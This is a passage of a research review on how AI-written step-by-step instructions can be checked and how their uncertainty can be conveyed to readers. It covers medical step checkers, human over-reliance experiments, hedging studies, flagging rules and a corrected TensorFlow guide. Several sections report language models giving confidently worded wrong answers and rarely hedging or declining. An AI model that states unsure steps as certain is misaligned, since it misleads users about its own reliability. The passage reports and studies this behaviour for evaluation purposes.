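Scoring only the final answer can hide faults in clinical reasoning. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested models on calculations that doctors use, such as estimates of kidney function. The original benchmark accepted any answer within 5% of the right one, so a model could pass with a body mass index of 28.8 when the true value was 30.0, the usual threshold for obesity.

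The researchers instead checked the formula, the values taken from the patient's notes, the arithmetic and the final answer. They counted a case as correct only if all four were right. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6% under this scoring. Not all of the drop comes from hidden reasoning errors, because they also removed 108 faulty cases and allowed much less rounding error.

Their method also measures the conditional correctness of each stage, which is 1 minus its hazard. In one test, letting the system look up formulas raised this figure for the formula stage from 46% to 93%.

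Separating the stages shows which errors a remedy reduces. For Llama-3.1-8B, looking up the formula and running the arithmetic as code cut formula errors from 757 to 170 and arithmetic errors from 426 to 74, but wrong values taken from the notes fell only from 301 to 237. A dosing guide has a similar weak point if the model must first find the patient's weight or kidney function in a record, though these tests didn't include writing instructions for someone to follow.

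### MedPRMBench and other medical step checkers

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether checkers can find errors in written medical reasoning. The test set has 6,500 questions, each with one correct and one faulty solution. Models inserted errors of 14 types, such as an invented test result, a wrong number, or a missing safety check or prerequisite. Each step is labeled as correct or incorrect, and 86 physicians reviewed the solutions. On a sample of 1,000 cases, two physicians working independently agreed on 84.7% of the steps.

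Each faulty solution also has one of four severity grades, which a rule assigns based on how much of the reasoning the errors disrupt and how critical the altered step is. The grades would make poor harm weights because nobody rated the likely harm to a patient, and 97.3% of the faulty test solutions fall into the top two grades.

The table gives results for the faulty solutions, in percent. PRMScore is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognizing correct steps.

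| Checker | Wrong steps found | Correct steps accepted | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the benchmark's data | 75.7 | 95.2 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5 | 69.1 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 31.7 | 94.5 | 62.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7 | 15.9 | 39.0 |

The trained checker had an advantage because the errors in its training data were planted in the same way as those in the test. The math checker, a process reward model, missed more than two thirds of the wrong steps. QwQ-32B found the most errors, but it did so by flagging nearly everything.

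The trained checker was weakest on some of the errors that matter most in care. It found 97.5% of wrong numbers and 94.6% of redundant steps, but only 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites. In a set with equal numbers of redundant steps and missing safety checks, it would find about 82% of the errors. If each missing safety check did ten times as much harm as a redundant step, the errors it found would account for 71% of the harm.

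Training data can narrow this gap. Zheng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size and found that including solutions with missing safety checks raised the detection rate for such errors by 20 percentage points and the false alarm rate on sound solutions by 1.6 points.

*FaithMed* (2026) uses step scores to train a medical reasoning model, rewarding steps for asking a clear question, finding evidence, and appraising and applying it. It compares each step with alternatives in a similar situation, so the reward shows which steps are better but not how likely each is to be right. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reliable medical checking must also draw on authoritative clinical evidence.

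### First aid that people carried out

Testing instructions with people is feasible. *Interventions to improve the quality of bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2019) reviews 42 studies of ways to improve CPR by bystanders, 32 of them randomized trials. In the trial reported in *Relief Alternatives during Resuscitation* (Pujalte-Jesús, Leal-Costa and colleagues, 2020), an expert gave untrained people either standardized or improvised instructions during a simulated emergency. The groups differed clearly in compression depth, pauses and overall score, so the way an expert phrases instructions can affect how well people carry them out.

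People's opinions of instructions are a poor substitute for measuring how well they perform with them. *Effects of an Automated External Defibrillator With Additional Video Instructions*, a 2021 trial, randomly assigned first-year medical students to a defibrillator with spoken instructions or one that also showed a video. Students rated the video as more supportive, but those who saw it performed CPR on a manikin no better overall and more often failed to release the chest fully between compressions.

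These trials didn't use instructions written by language models, and most tests of AI advice have assessed only the text. Murk, Goralnick and colleagues (2023) tested four voice assistants and ChatGPT 3.5 in *Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants*. Of the 17 replies that gave CPR instructions, 71% described where to put the hands, 47% how deep to press and 35% how fast. In *DispatchMAS* (2025), four physicians rated an AI emergency dispatcher in 100 simulated calls. *Artificial Intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation training*, a 2025 review, found 15 relevant publications, all but one of them proofs of concept in an artificial setting.

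A model that watched the person could in principle update its forecast after each step, but the models tested so far have judged physical skill poorly. *SiMing-Bench* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 200 videos of medical students performing CPR, using a defibrillator and ventilating a patient with a bag and mask. Two physicians scored the same steps with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.73. The best model reached 0.05, and the best result was only 0.075 even when the video was cut into single steps.

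For CPR, a manikin with sensors could supply the labels instead, so a wrong instruction would hurt nobody. A model would write the instructions and forecast, for each step, the chance that an untrained adult performs it correctly. Physicians would set the harm weights before the first attempt. The sensors would record the depth and timing of every compression.

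## How people rely on step-by-step instructions

A wrong step does no damage if the reader notices it and does something else. Whether a faulty installation guide works may therefore depend on how much the reader trusts it.

### Measuring over-reliance

A test of over-reliance needs advice with known errors, so that the tester knows which advice people should reject. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, call it over-reliance when a person accepts wrong advice and under-reliance when a person rejects correct advice. Let O be the share of wrong advice that people accept, U the share of correct advice that they reject, and b the share of advice that is correct. The share of correct responses is then

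$$A=b(1-U)+(1-b)(1-O)$$

Suppose one reader accepts every step, while another catches half of the wrong steps but also rejects 10% of the sound ones. In a test where half of the steps are wrong, the trusting reader responds correctly 50% of the time and the careful reader 70%. If only 5% of the steps are wrong, the trusting reader scores 95% and the careful reader 88%. A test with many planted errors can therefore favor habits that would lower accuracy in ordinary use, so testers should report O and U separately.

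*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a person over-relies only when they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. Suppose 70 of 100 people with the faulty TensorFlow guide install version 2.11, and 40 of 100 people without a guide also install it. Seventy people followed wrong advice, but the guide caused a net increase of only 30 failures.

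Hunter and colleagues propose that organizations run reliance drills, in which an investigator secretly plants mistakes in the AI advice that staff use at work. Anyone who reports the mistake passes. The method resembles the fake scam emails companies send to their employees. Surprise drills are realistic, but they are risky when decisions are urgent or irreversible, so the most dangerous work needs a separate training environment. Drills can also teach people to reject good advice.

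Counting accepted errors doesn't explain why people accepted them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to false AI answers and distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. A reader who doubts the TensorFlow version may never look it up, or may misread the version table. Nearly all the studies in the review measured whether people acted on the answer, but few directly measured doubt or checking.

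### Three chances to catch an error

With a procedure, people can catch an error while reading the plan, while doing the step, or when they see the result. Let r be the chance of catching it while reading, d the chance of catching it during the step if they missed it before, and e the chance of catching it at the end if they missed it twice. The error then gets past them with probability

$$(1-r)(1-d)(1-e)$$

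In the TensorFlow guide, r is probably low, because the reader has to know about the version limit. The install command runs without an error, so d is close to zero. The check in step 10 makes e high, but by then the user has installed everything. In the gastric bypass example, catching the mistake at the end is too late, because the dye has already run down the bowel.

Most tests of reliance on AI measure only one of these chances, usually r. A procedure can still succeed when r is low, and a high r doesn't help with errors that become visible only during the work.

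### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now show a plan before they carry out a request. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about such a plan help people notice its faults. In their online experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and the drafts based on them. The tasks all involved writing, such as analyzing product reviews or summarizing a news article, and nobody carried out a physical or technical procedure.

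GPT-4o wrote one plan and one draft for each of five tasks, and every participant saw the same versions. Two plans were sound. The researchers had GPT-4o put one error into each of the other three: an incorrect step, a missing step, or unnecessary steps. The drafts followed the plans, including the errors. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered the questions for their group, rated its readiness again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted accepting faulty work as over-reliance and rejecting sound work as under-reliance.

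The four groups differed only in what came between the two ratings:

- **Assumptions (45 people):** They chose at least one step and identified what the AI had assumed in it, from a list or in their own words.
- **What if (50 people):** They chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both (59 people):** They answered the assumption questions, then the what-if questions.
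- **No questions (60 people):** They clicked a button to continue.

The assumptions group had the lowest rate of over-reliance and the what-if group the highest. No other two groups differed significantly in over-reliance, so the experiment doesn't establish that assumption questions work better than no questions. The published effect size also implies that the test treated 285 answers from 95 people as independent, which overstates the evidence. The assumptions group also had the lowest rate of under-reliance, but the groups didn't differ significantly on that measure.

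A model in the appendix, which adjusts for the task and for differences between people, seems to contradict the main result. It estimates accuracy at 33% for the group given assumption questions and 52% for the group given no questions. The model may be counting wrong judgments as right ones, since it also shows people doing better on the faulty plans than on the sound ones, the opposite of the raw results. If so, accuracy was 67% with assumption questions and 48% without questions. Even then, the appendix reports conflicting tests of that difference (p = 0.002 and p = 0.33).

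Participants rated the combination of assumption and what-if questions as significantly more helpful than either kind alone, but it did not significantly reduce over-reliance. They also found it more demanding than the assumption questions. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that people found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumption questions, but their ratings did not differ significantly. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried versions with assumption questions, what-if questions and no questions, six preferred the assumption questions and four preferred the what-if questions.

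The interviews suggest how the assumption questions might help. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking. When asked about assumptions, the participant went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information the task didn't provide. Before the questions appeared, only four of the 12 interviewees had started with the plan, while five had concentrated on the draft.

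For the TensorFlow guide, an assumption question about step 9 could lead a reader to ask whether the newest version supports graphics cards on Windows. A what-if question might only lead the reader to imagine the installation failing, when the actual problem is that the wrong version installs successfully. But an assumption question helps only if the reader can check the assumption.

Nobody did the tasks without AI, so the experiment measures how often people accepted errors, not over-reliance as Hunter and colleagues define it. Also, three of the five plans were faulty, probably a higher share than most users encounter.

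### Editing the plan or approving each action

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, let people intervene before and during an agent's work. The agent, built on the now-old model GPT-3.5-turbo, handled six everyday tasks in a simulation. For each task, it wrote a plan, then turned each main step into one action. The 248 participants were in four groups, which could edit the plan, approve or change each action, do both, or do neither.

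The plans for the first three tasks in the table were flawed, and the other three were sound. The figures show how often the agent, with any help from the participant, reached a correct result.

| Task | No involvement | Approve actions | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
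| Alarm setting | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight booking | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The differences in the averages are not significant, but people's involvement clearly mattered in some tasks. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. People could fix this by editing the plan, but few succeeded. The alarm plan was already correct, and editing it made the results worse. The trip plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that broke the user's requirements. People who approved each action could correct that choice, yet more than three quarters of them still got a wrong result.

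People trusted bad plans about as much as good ones. Among the participants who couldn't edit the plan, an average of 87% trusted the sound plans to give a correct outcome, and 87% trusted the flawed ones. Letting people edit the plan or approve actions did not significantly improve the match between trust and quality in any task, and editing made the match worse in the alarm task. Involvement also lowered people's confidence and made the work more demanding.

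He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as justified only if the plan had the top quality rating. By that standard, trusting the credit card plan was wrong, although it worked 78% of the time without participants' involvement, and trusting the trip plan was right, although it worked only 6% of the time. Part of the apparent misjudgment comes from scoring participants' answers against plan quality, when they had said whether they expected a correct outcome.

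These results concern people supervising an agent. When a person follows a written guide, the execution errors are the person's own instead of the agent's. The finding that carries over best is that people trust plans that merely look complete. One participant explained, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

### Seeing the model's answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared people's answers with and without help from GPT-5-mini. The questions tested knowledge, reading and detecting deception, not procedures. On the questions where the model was least confident, some people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

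On 122 of these questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, a significant gain, and by 5.3 points on questions the model got wrong, which could be due to chance. About two thirds of the overall gain therefore came from questions the model got right. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

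Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance. The averages don't show over-reliance as Hunter and colleagues define it, however, because people who saw the model's answers did no worse than people working alone on the questions the model got wrong. The model's help did little to make them better at correcting its errors.

In another condition, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones on average and asked people for the answers it was unsure of. The gain was no longer concentrated on questions that the model got right, but the results varied widely. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and fell by 42 points on graduate-level science. Accuracy on detecting deception did not improve, apparently because the model split the topic of a conversation into smaller questions and never asked whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously. A list of checks for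 a guide can fail in the same way. Checking every command in the TensorFlow guide for typos would not reveal that the version is wrong for the goal.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations don't always make people more careful. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of getting the right answer. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people are tempted to accept the advice.

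In five studies, 731 people used a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. As the mazes got harder, explanations reduced over-reliance, because checking an explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Simpler explanations reduced it more, and so did a larger payment for correct answers.

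Blanchard and colleagues' review fits this account. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or inconsistencies, while explanations alone could make them rely more on both right and wrong answers. A link to the Windows line in the version table would help readers check step 9, while a sentence saying that TensorFlow 2.11 is the latest release only makes the step sound reasonable.

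The effort of checking adds up over a long guide. In the earlier example of 20 independent steps at 97% each, the chance of failure is 46%. If a failure wastes two hours, the expected loss is about 55 minutes. Checking every step at ten minutes each would take 200 minutes, so a sensible reader would skip most of the checks. If links cut each check to one minute, checking everything would take 20 minutes and be worthwhile, provided the checks catch the errors. People who accept a long guide without checking it may therefore be careless or may be making a reasonable choice.

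### Physical procedures

Studies of physical tasks are smaller, and none of those described here measures how often people catch planted errors. Zhang, Yan and Suzuki (2025), in *From Following to Understanding*, had 16 people make pour-over coffee and assemble an electronic circuit while a headset displayed the instructions. Some of the instructions came with questions that challenged assumptions, linked a step to its result or described a hypothetical situation. With these questions, participants scored higher on a quiz about the task and asked for more information. The study shows that such questions can work during physical tasks, but because the instructions were meant to be correct, it doesn't show that the questions help people reject a wrong step.

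Checking can take much more effort with physical objects. In *Lost in Instructions*, Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) observed blind people using ChatGPT and Be My AI, an app that describes images, to assemble, operate and troubleshoot household products. Nobody completed a task independently, and fewer than half of the steps were correct under a scoring rule that counted every step after an error as wrong. In one example, ChatGPT misidentified a part in an assembly manual and invented a feature of another. A blind person could not check the description against the picture at a glance, as a sighted person could.

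*Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) includes the missing baseline. Twelve people each did the same recipe or medical task three times: without help, with paper instructions and with an AI agent. The researchers varied the order, which spreads the effect of practice across the conditions but doesn't remove it. The randomized trial with laboratory novices also had a comparison group without models, but its researchers didn't plant errors in the advice. *Generative Tutorial* (2026), a 24-participant study of AI-generated pictures for physical tasks, leaves the effect of different errors on people's actions to future work.

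The argument about the effort of checking probably also applies to physical procedures, but the measured error rates may not. A part that doesn't fit can reveal a mistake the reader missed in the text. But someone with wet hands or a patient in front of them is less likely to stop and look something up.

### Whether one caught error changes later checking

A reader who catches an error in step 5 might check the remaining steps more carefully, stop using the guide, or assume that it was the only error. None of these studies measured which happens.

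*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how seeing a tool's errors affects later use of it. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for a correct diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

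For someone who cares only about the average payoff, a bid of 27 cents implies a 54% chance of success and a bid of 21 cents implies 42%. The implied chance fell by 12 points, while the tool's demonstrated success rate fell by 40 points, from 90% to 50%. The bids also reflect people's attitudes to risk and confidence in their own prompts, so they don't measure trust in the tool alone. The experiment measured whether people would use the tool again, but not how carefully they would check its work.

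*Integrative Object and Pose to Task Detection* (2020), a test of headset instructions for an assembly task, reports that users became more alert after their first mistake. But this was an informal observation, and the mistakes were the users' own.

Comparing people who caught an early error with those who missed it would be a misleading way to test whether catching one error affects later checking, because the first group would contain more careful readers. Suppose half of all readers are careful and catch any error 80% of the time, the other half catch 20%, and catching one error has no effect on later checking. Among those who catch the first error, 68% will still catch the second, compared with 32% of those who miss the first.

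A fair test would assign an early error at random. Everyone would follow a 20-step guide with a subtle error in step 15. For a random half of them, step 5 would also contain an error that almost everyone would notice. The tester would compare how many people in each half catch the error in step 15 and how often they reject correct steps between the two. If the early error raised the share who catch the later one from 40% to 50%, a test with about 390 people in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

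## How to tell the user what is uncertain

Readers rarely have time to check every step, so a guide needs some way of directing them to the steps most likely to be wrong. The table shows five ways to express doubt about the TensorFlow guide. (The percentages are invented.)

| Form | Example | Helps the reader decide | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probability for the whole | "This works for about 8 in 10 people." | Whether to start | Doesn't show where the trouble is |
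| A number for every step | "Step 6: 98%. Step 7: 92%." | Which step to suspect | The reader has to combine the numbers |
| Marks on a few steps | Step 7 in yellow | Where to look | Unmarked steps may seem safe |
| A verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but I think you need 2.10." | Whether to look something up | People read the same words differently |
| A check | "Run this command. It should print 2.10." | Whether the step worked | Takes time and catches only some faults |

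A guide can combine several of these forms.

### Why numbers for every step mislead

If ten independent steps each have a 98% chance of success, all ten will succeed only 82% of the time. Few readers will multiply the probabilities, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that people who guess instead tend to guess too high.

*On the subjective probability of compound events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973) reports experiments in which people chose between a bet on a single event and a bet on a series of events all happening. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) gives an example with marbles. People could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles, returning the marble each time. Most preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning is 48% (0.9⁷) and the first bet's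 is 50%.

They made the opposite mistake with a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles. The chance of winning is 52%, but most people preferred the single draw at 50%. Tversky and Kahneman explain both mistakes by anchoring, in which people start from the probability of one draw and adjust it too little. They expected the same bias to make people too optimistic about plans that need every stage to succeed, and a reader who sees "98%" ten times starts from a very high anchor.

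Marble draws are repetitive and unconnected, unlike the steps of a guide. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom also tested one-off events and causally linked events. People seemed to use different strategies in different situations, but all the strategies led to overestimates.

More experience with the separate events doesn't remove the bias. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, showed 29 students samples of marbles from five boxes and asked for the chance of drawing particular marbles. For a single box, the estimates were 3 points too high on average. For a combination of marbles from two boxes, they were 18 points too high, and still 17 points too high after the students saw twice as many marbles. About half the time, students rated the combination as more likely than one of its parts.

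A weighted average described most participants' estimates better than multiplication did. For two events with probabilities $p_A<p_B$, the model is

$$\hat p=\beta\,p_A+(1-\beta)\,p_B$$

with a weight β between 0.5 and 1. For steps at 80% and 98% and a β of 0.8, the estimate is 84%, but the product is 78%. Someone who averages ten steps at 98% gets 98%, which is 16 points too high.

In a second experiment, the students' overestimates shrank when they had memory aids showing the separate probabilities. Printing a probability beside each step might help in the same way, but the people betting on marbles also knew the proportions and still chose badly. Printing the combined probability is safer. The guide can still give the probability for each step on request, for someone tracing a fault.

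### Plain statements and hedges

Language models have long tended not to express doubt in words. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on multiple-choice questions. The models rarely hedged unless prompted to express their certainty or explain their reasoning. Answers with confident wording such as "I'm certain" were wrong 47% of the time.

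The same study found that people treat a plain statement as a confident one. In a trivia game, 25 people saw only the beginning of an AI's answer about a country's capital, and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time. A step without a hedge may therefore seem certain to the reader even if the model had no basis for confidence.

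False confidence also had a lasting effect. In a version of the game with feedback, the AI gave five confidently worded wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. After that, its wording always matched its accuracy, but players made the right choice in only 86% of the remaining rounds. In another group, the AI's early mistakes were hedges on correct answers, and players later made the right choice 98% of the time.

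Zhou and colleagues trace the models' reluctance to express uncertainty back to training on human preferences. They tested an open-source reward model, which scores replies so that a language model can learn to produce ones people like. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86.

The models in that study are now outdated, but newer ones also tend to answer when they should hold back. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that most frontier models rarely decline to answer a question and give many false answers as a result.

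### How the wording changes what people do

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in an AI's answers to medical questions. The 404 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions and could use any source. Three groups also saw an AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong. In two of those groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

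| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Of the two groups that saw hedges, only the first-person group differed significantly from the group that saw AI answers without hedges. The group without AI also differed significantly from the group that saw answers without hedges on both measures. For people without AI, "agreed" means they reached the same answer on their own.

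The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so the hedges didn't show which answers were wrong. The gain in accuracy probably came from people being more careful throughout, since accuracy in the first-person group was about the same on hedged answers (75.7%) as on the others (73.6%). Caution helps when half the answers are wrong, but if 95% of the steps in a guide were right, the same hedges could do more harm than good.

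Participants who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, rating their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 without hedges. Companies may therefore be reluctant to use these hedges. Microsoft's design guidance includes them as a way to reduce over-reliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users.

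A hedge also has less effect in some languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer the same questions in five languages. GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak. But bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. They also relied on strongly worded answers more often in Japanese (79% of the time) than in English (66%). GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 15% of the time in Japanese and 11% in English. Rathi and colleagues therefore estimate that people would rely on a wrong answer in 11.7% of strongly worded cases in Japanese and 7.5% in English. Translating a guide's hedges word for word may therefore change how cautious its readers are.

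The wording around a hedge also affects how much people rely on it. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) found that people relied less on a moderately confident phrase from an AI that usually sounded certain than from one that usually sounded unsure. "Probably" in step 7 would therefore be a stronger warning in a guide that is otherwise firmly worded than in one that says "probably" in every step. Adding greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by less than 2 points on average. Reliance differed by up to 30 points between users who saw the AI as more or less competent, but that is a correlation, not the effect of a greeting.

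*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's confidence, people's confidence came closer to the model's, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A long justification for a doubtful step could therefore make readers confident in it despite a hedge.

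All of these experiments used single answers. They support stating doubt clearly and in the first person, but they don't show how people respond to a hedge in the middle of a procedure.

### Marking the doubtful parts

The closest test of marking uncertain parts of an answer used code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short tasks, each with a faulty solution written by Codex, a 2022 OpenAI model. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on the tokens Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on places that people were likely to edit. The researchers found those places by asking six other programmers to correct each solution and marking whatever at least four of them changed. Both kinds of highlighting covered about 200 characters in total.

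| | No highlights | Unlikely tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (10-minute limit) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |

With likely edits highlighted, programmers were significantly faster than with unlikely tokens highlighted, and they added significantly less code than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting unlikely tokens had no measurable benefit over no highlights.

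In one task, the program had to convert a number to base 7, and Codex's solution put an extra "0" at the end of every result. The likely-edit highlight covered only that "0", while the unlikely-token highlights fell on correct words such as "if" and "return", where the model could have continued in several valid ways. In the TensorFlow guide, unlikely-token highlights might mark "Miniconda" and miss the wrong version number.

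The likely-edit marks were almost an answer key because other people had already corrected the same code. The study therefore shows that good marks help, but not that a model can produce them for a new guide. A publisher could get comparable marks for a popular guide by recording where readers got stuck or changed a command.

Even when a guide marks its uncertain steps well, a reader who checks only those steps could also miss an error elsewhere. Similarly, deleting an extra "0" from one program was enough to pass all the tests, but the program would still have failed in one unusual case.

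In interviews, the programmers preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they found distracting. They also wanted explanations of why the model was uncertain and a setting for how much to highlight.

### When to flag a step

A flag is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents is greater than the cost of the check. Let e be the chance that the step is wrong, v the chance that the check catches the error, h the harm averted by catching it, and c the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is eh. With one, it is c + e(1 − v)h. The check therefore reduces the expected loss when

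$$e\,v\,h>c$$

This threshold extends the one from the section on medical procedures to checks that sometimes miss the error. The term c should include any time lost when the check wrongly rejects a correct step.

The table applies the rule to three steps, with a check that takes two minutes and catches 90% of errors. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Step | Chance of error | Harm averted | Expected saving | Flag? |
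|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create an environment | 1% | 60 min | 0.5 min | No |
| Install TensorFlow 2.10 | 8% | 60 min | 4.3 min | Yes |
| Erase a disk | 0.2% | 40 hours | 4.3 min | Yes |

The disk step should be flagged even though it is 40 times less likely to be wrong than the TensorFlow step. Under these assumptions, a step that the user can undo needs a flag if its chance of error is above 3.7%, while the threshold for erasing the disk is 0.09%. The check also has to come before an irreversible step, because finding out that the disk was the wrong one after the command has run doesn't prevent the harm.

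Lin and colleagues describe the more general idea, intervention advantage, for AI agents. It is the expected benefit of intervening at a given point minus the expected benefit of carrying on:

$$A_i(h_t)=\mathbb{E}[U\mid \mathrm{do}(i),h_t]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{continue},h_t]$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step t, i is the intervention, and U measures how good the outcome is. For a warning that prompts a check, the difference is evh − c, so the flagging rule is a special case. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person. Even if the two mistakes are equally likely, checking the recipient first is worth far more than checking the file.

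Intervention advantage can also be low when the risk is high. If a graphics card is too old for the guide, a warning at step 7 won't help its owner, who needs to know the requirement before step 1.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, tested the idea with agents. They restarted runs from the same point with different actions to see where intervening helped. They then trained a controller to predict the benefit of intervening instead of the chance of failure. In ALFWorld, this cut the average benefit lost through bad decisions from 0.51 to 0.09. On 300 new tasks in which the agent could hand over to a stronger model, their controller handed over in 35% and the agent succeeded in 45%. With a controller that responded to predicted failure, the agent handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%. The gains were small on two tests of reasoning. Nobody has run the equivalent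 experiment with written instructions, which would have to compare readers with and without a warning at the same step.

### The cost of too many warnings

Warnings can make people change steps that were right. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a condition for when interrupting an agent helps. If p is the chance that a run would fail, r the chance that an interruption rescues a failing run, and d the chance that it ruins a successful one, interrupting raises the success rate only when

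$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}$$

In its tests, interruptions consistently hurt agents that usually succeeded and sometimes caused their performance to collapse. Agents that usually failed improved modestly, and even an idealized critic added only about 1 to 3 percentage points.

The same formula can apply to a reader. Suppose a vague warning leads 30% of readers to fix a step when it is wrong, but also leads 10% to change it when it is correct. The warning helps only if the step is wrong more than 25% of the time. A clear test might reduce the 10% to 0.5%, because readers whose result matches the expected output have no reason to change anything. The threshold would fall to 1.6%. This is a good reason to include a test with each flag, not just a hedge.

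Poor discrimination also leads to many needless flags, even if the confidence is well calibrated. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* gives the example of a model that answers 25% of questions wrongly. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers. Out of 100 answers, it would withhold about 38 correct and 23 wrong ones. A guide that flagged steps this way would flag about 60% of them, and most of the flags would be false alarms. False alarms also add up over a long guide, as the laboratory protocol checkers showed.

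If readers will spend only ten minutes on checks, the guide should include the checks that prevent the most expected harm per minute. Questions that make readers reflect on an assumption also take effort, so they belong only on flagged steps. The studies described here don't show how many flags a guide can include before readers start to ignore them.

### An installation guide rewritten

Here is a corrected version of the TensorFlow guide with eight steps. It leaves out the pip upgrade and combines creating the environment with activating it.

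> About 9 in 10 people with a Windows computer and a supported NVIDIA card should have TensorFlow running on the card within an hour if they do the tests in steps 6 and 7, where problems are most likely.
>
> 1. Install Microsoft's Visual C++ package.
> 2. Turn on long file paths in Windows.
> 3. Install Miniconda and open its command window.
> 4. Run `conda create --name tf python=3.9`, then `conda activate tf`.
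> 5. Install the driver for your NVIDIA card.
> 6. **Check this step.** Run `conda install -c conda-forge cudatoolkit=11.2 cudnn=8.1.0`. I'm not certain that these versions match TensorFlow 2.10.
>    To test this, run `conda list cud` and compare the two version numbers with the 2.10 row for Windows graphics cards in TensorFlow's table of tested versions. If they differ, install the versions in the table.
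> 7. **Check this step.** Run `pip install "tensorflow<2.11" "numpy<2"`. Later versions of TensorFlow can't use the card on Windows.
>    To test this, run `python -c "import tensorflow as tf; print(tf.__version__)"`. The last line should begin with 2.10. If it doesn't, make sure that the environment from step 4 is active and repeat step 7.
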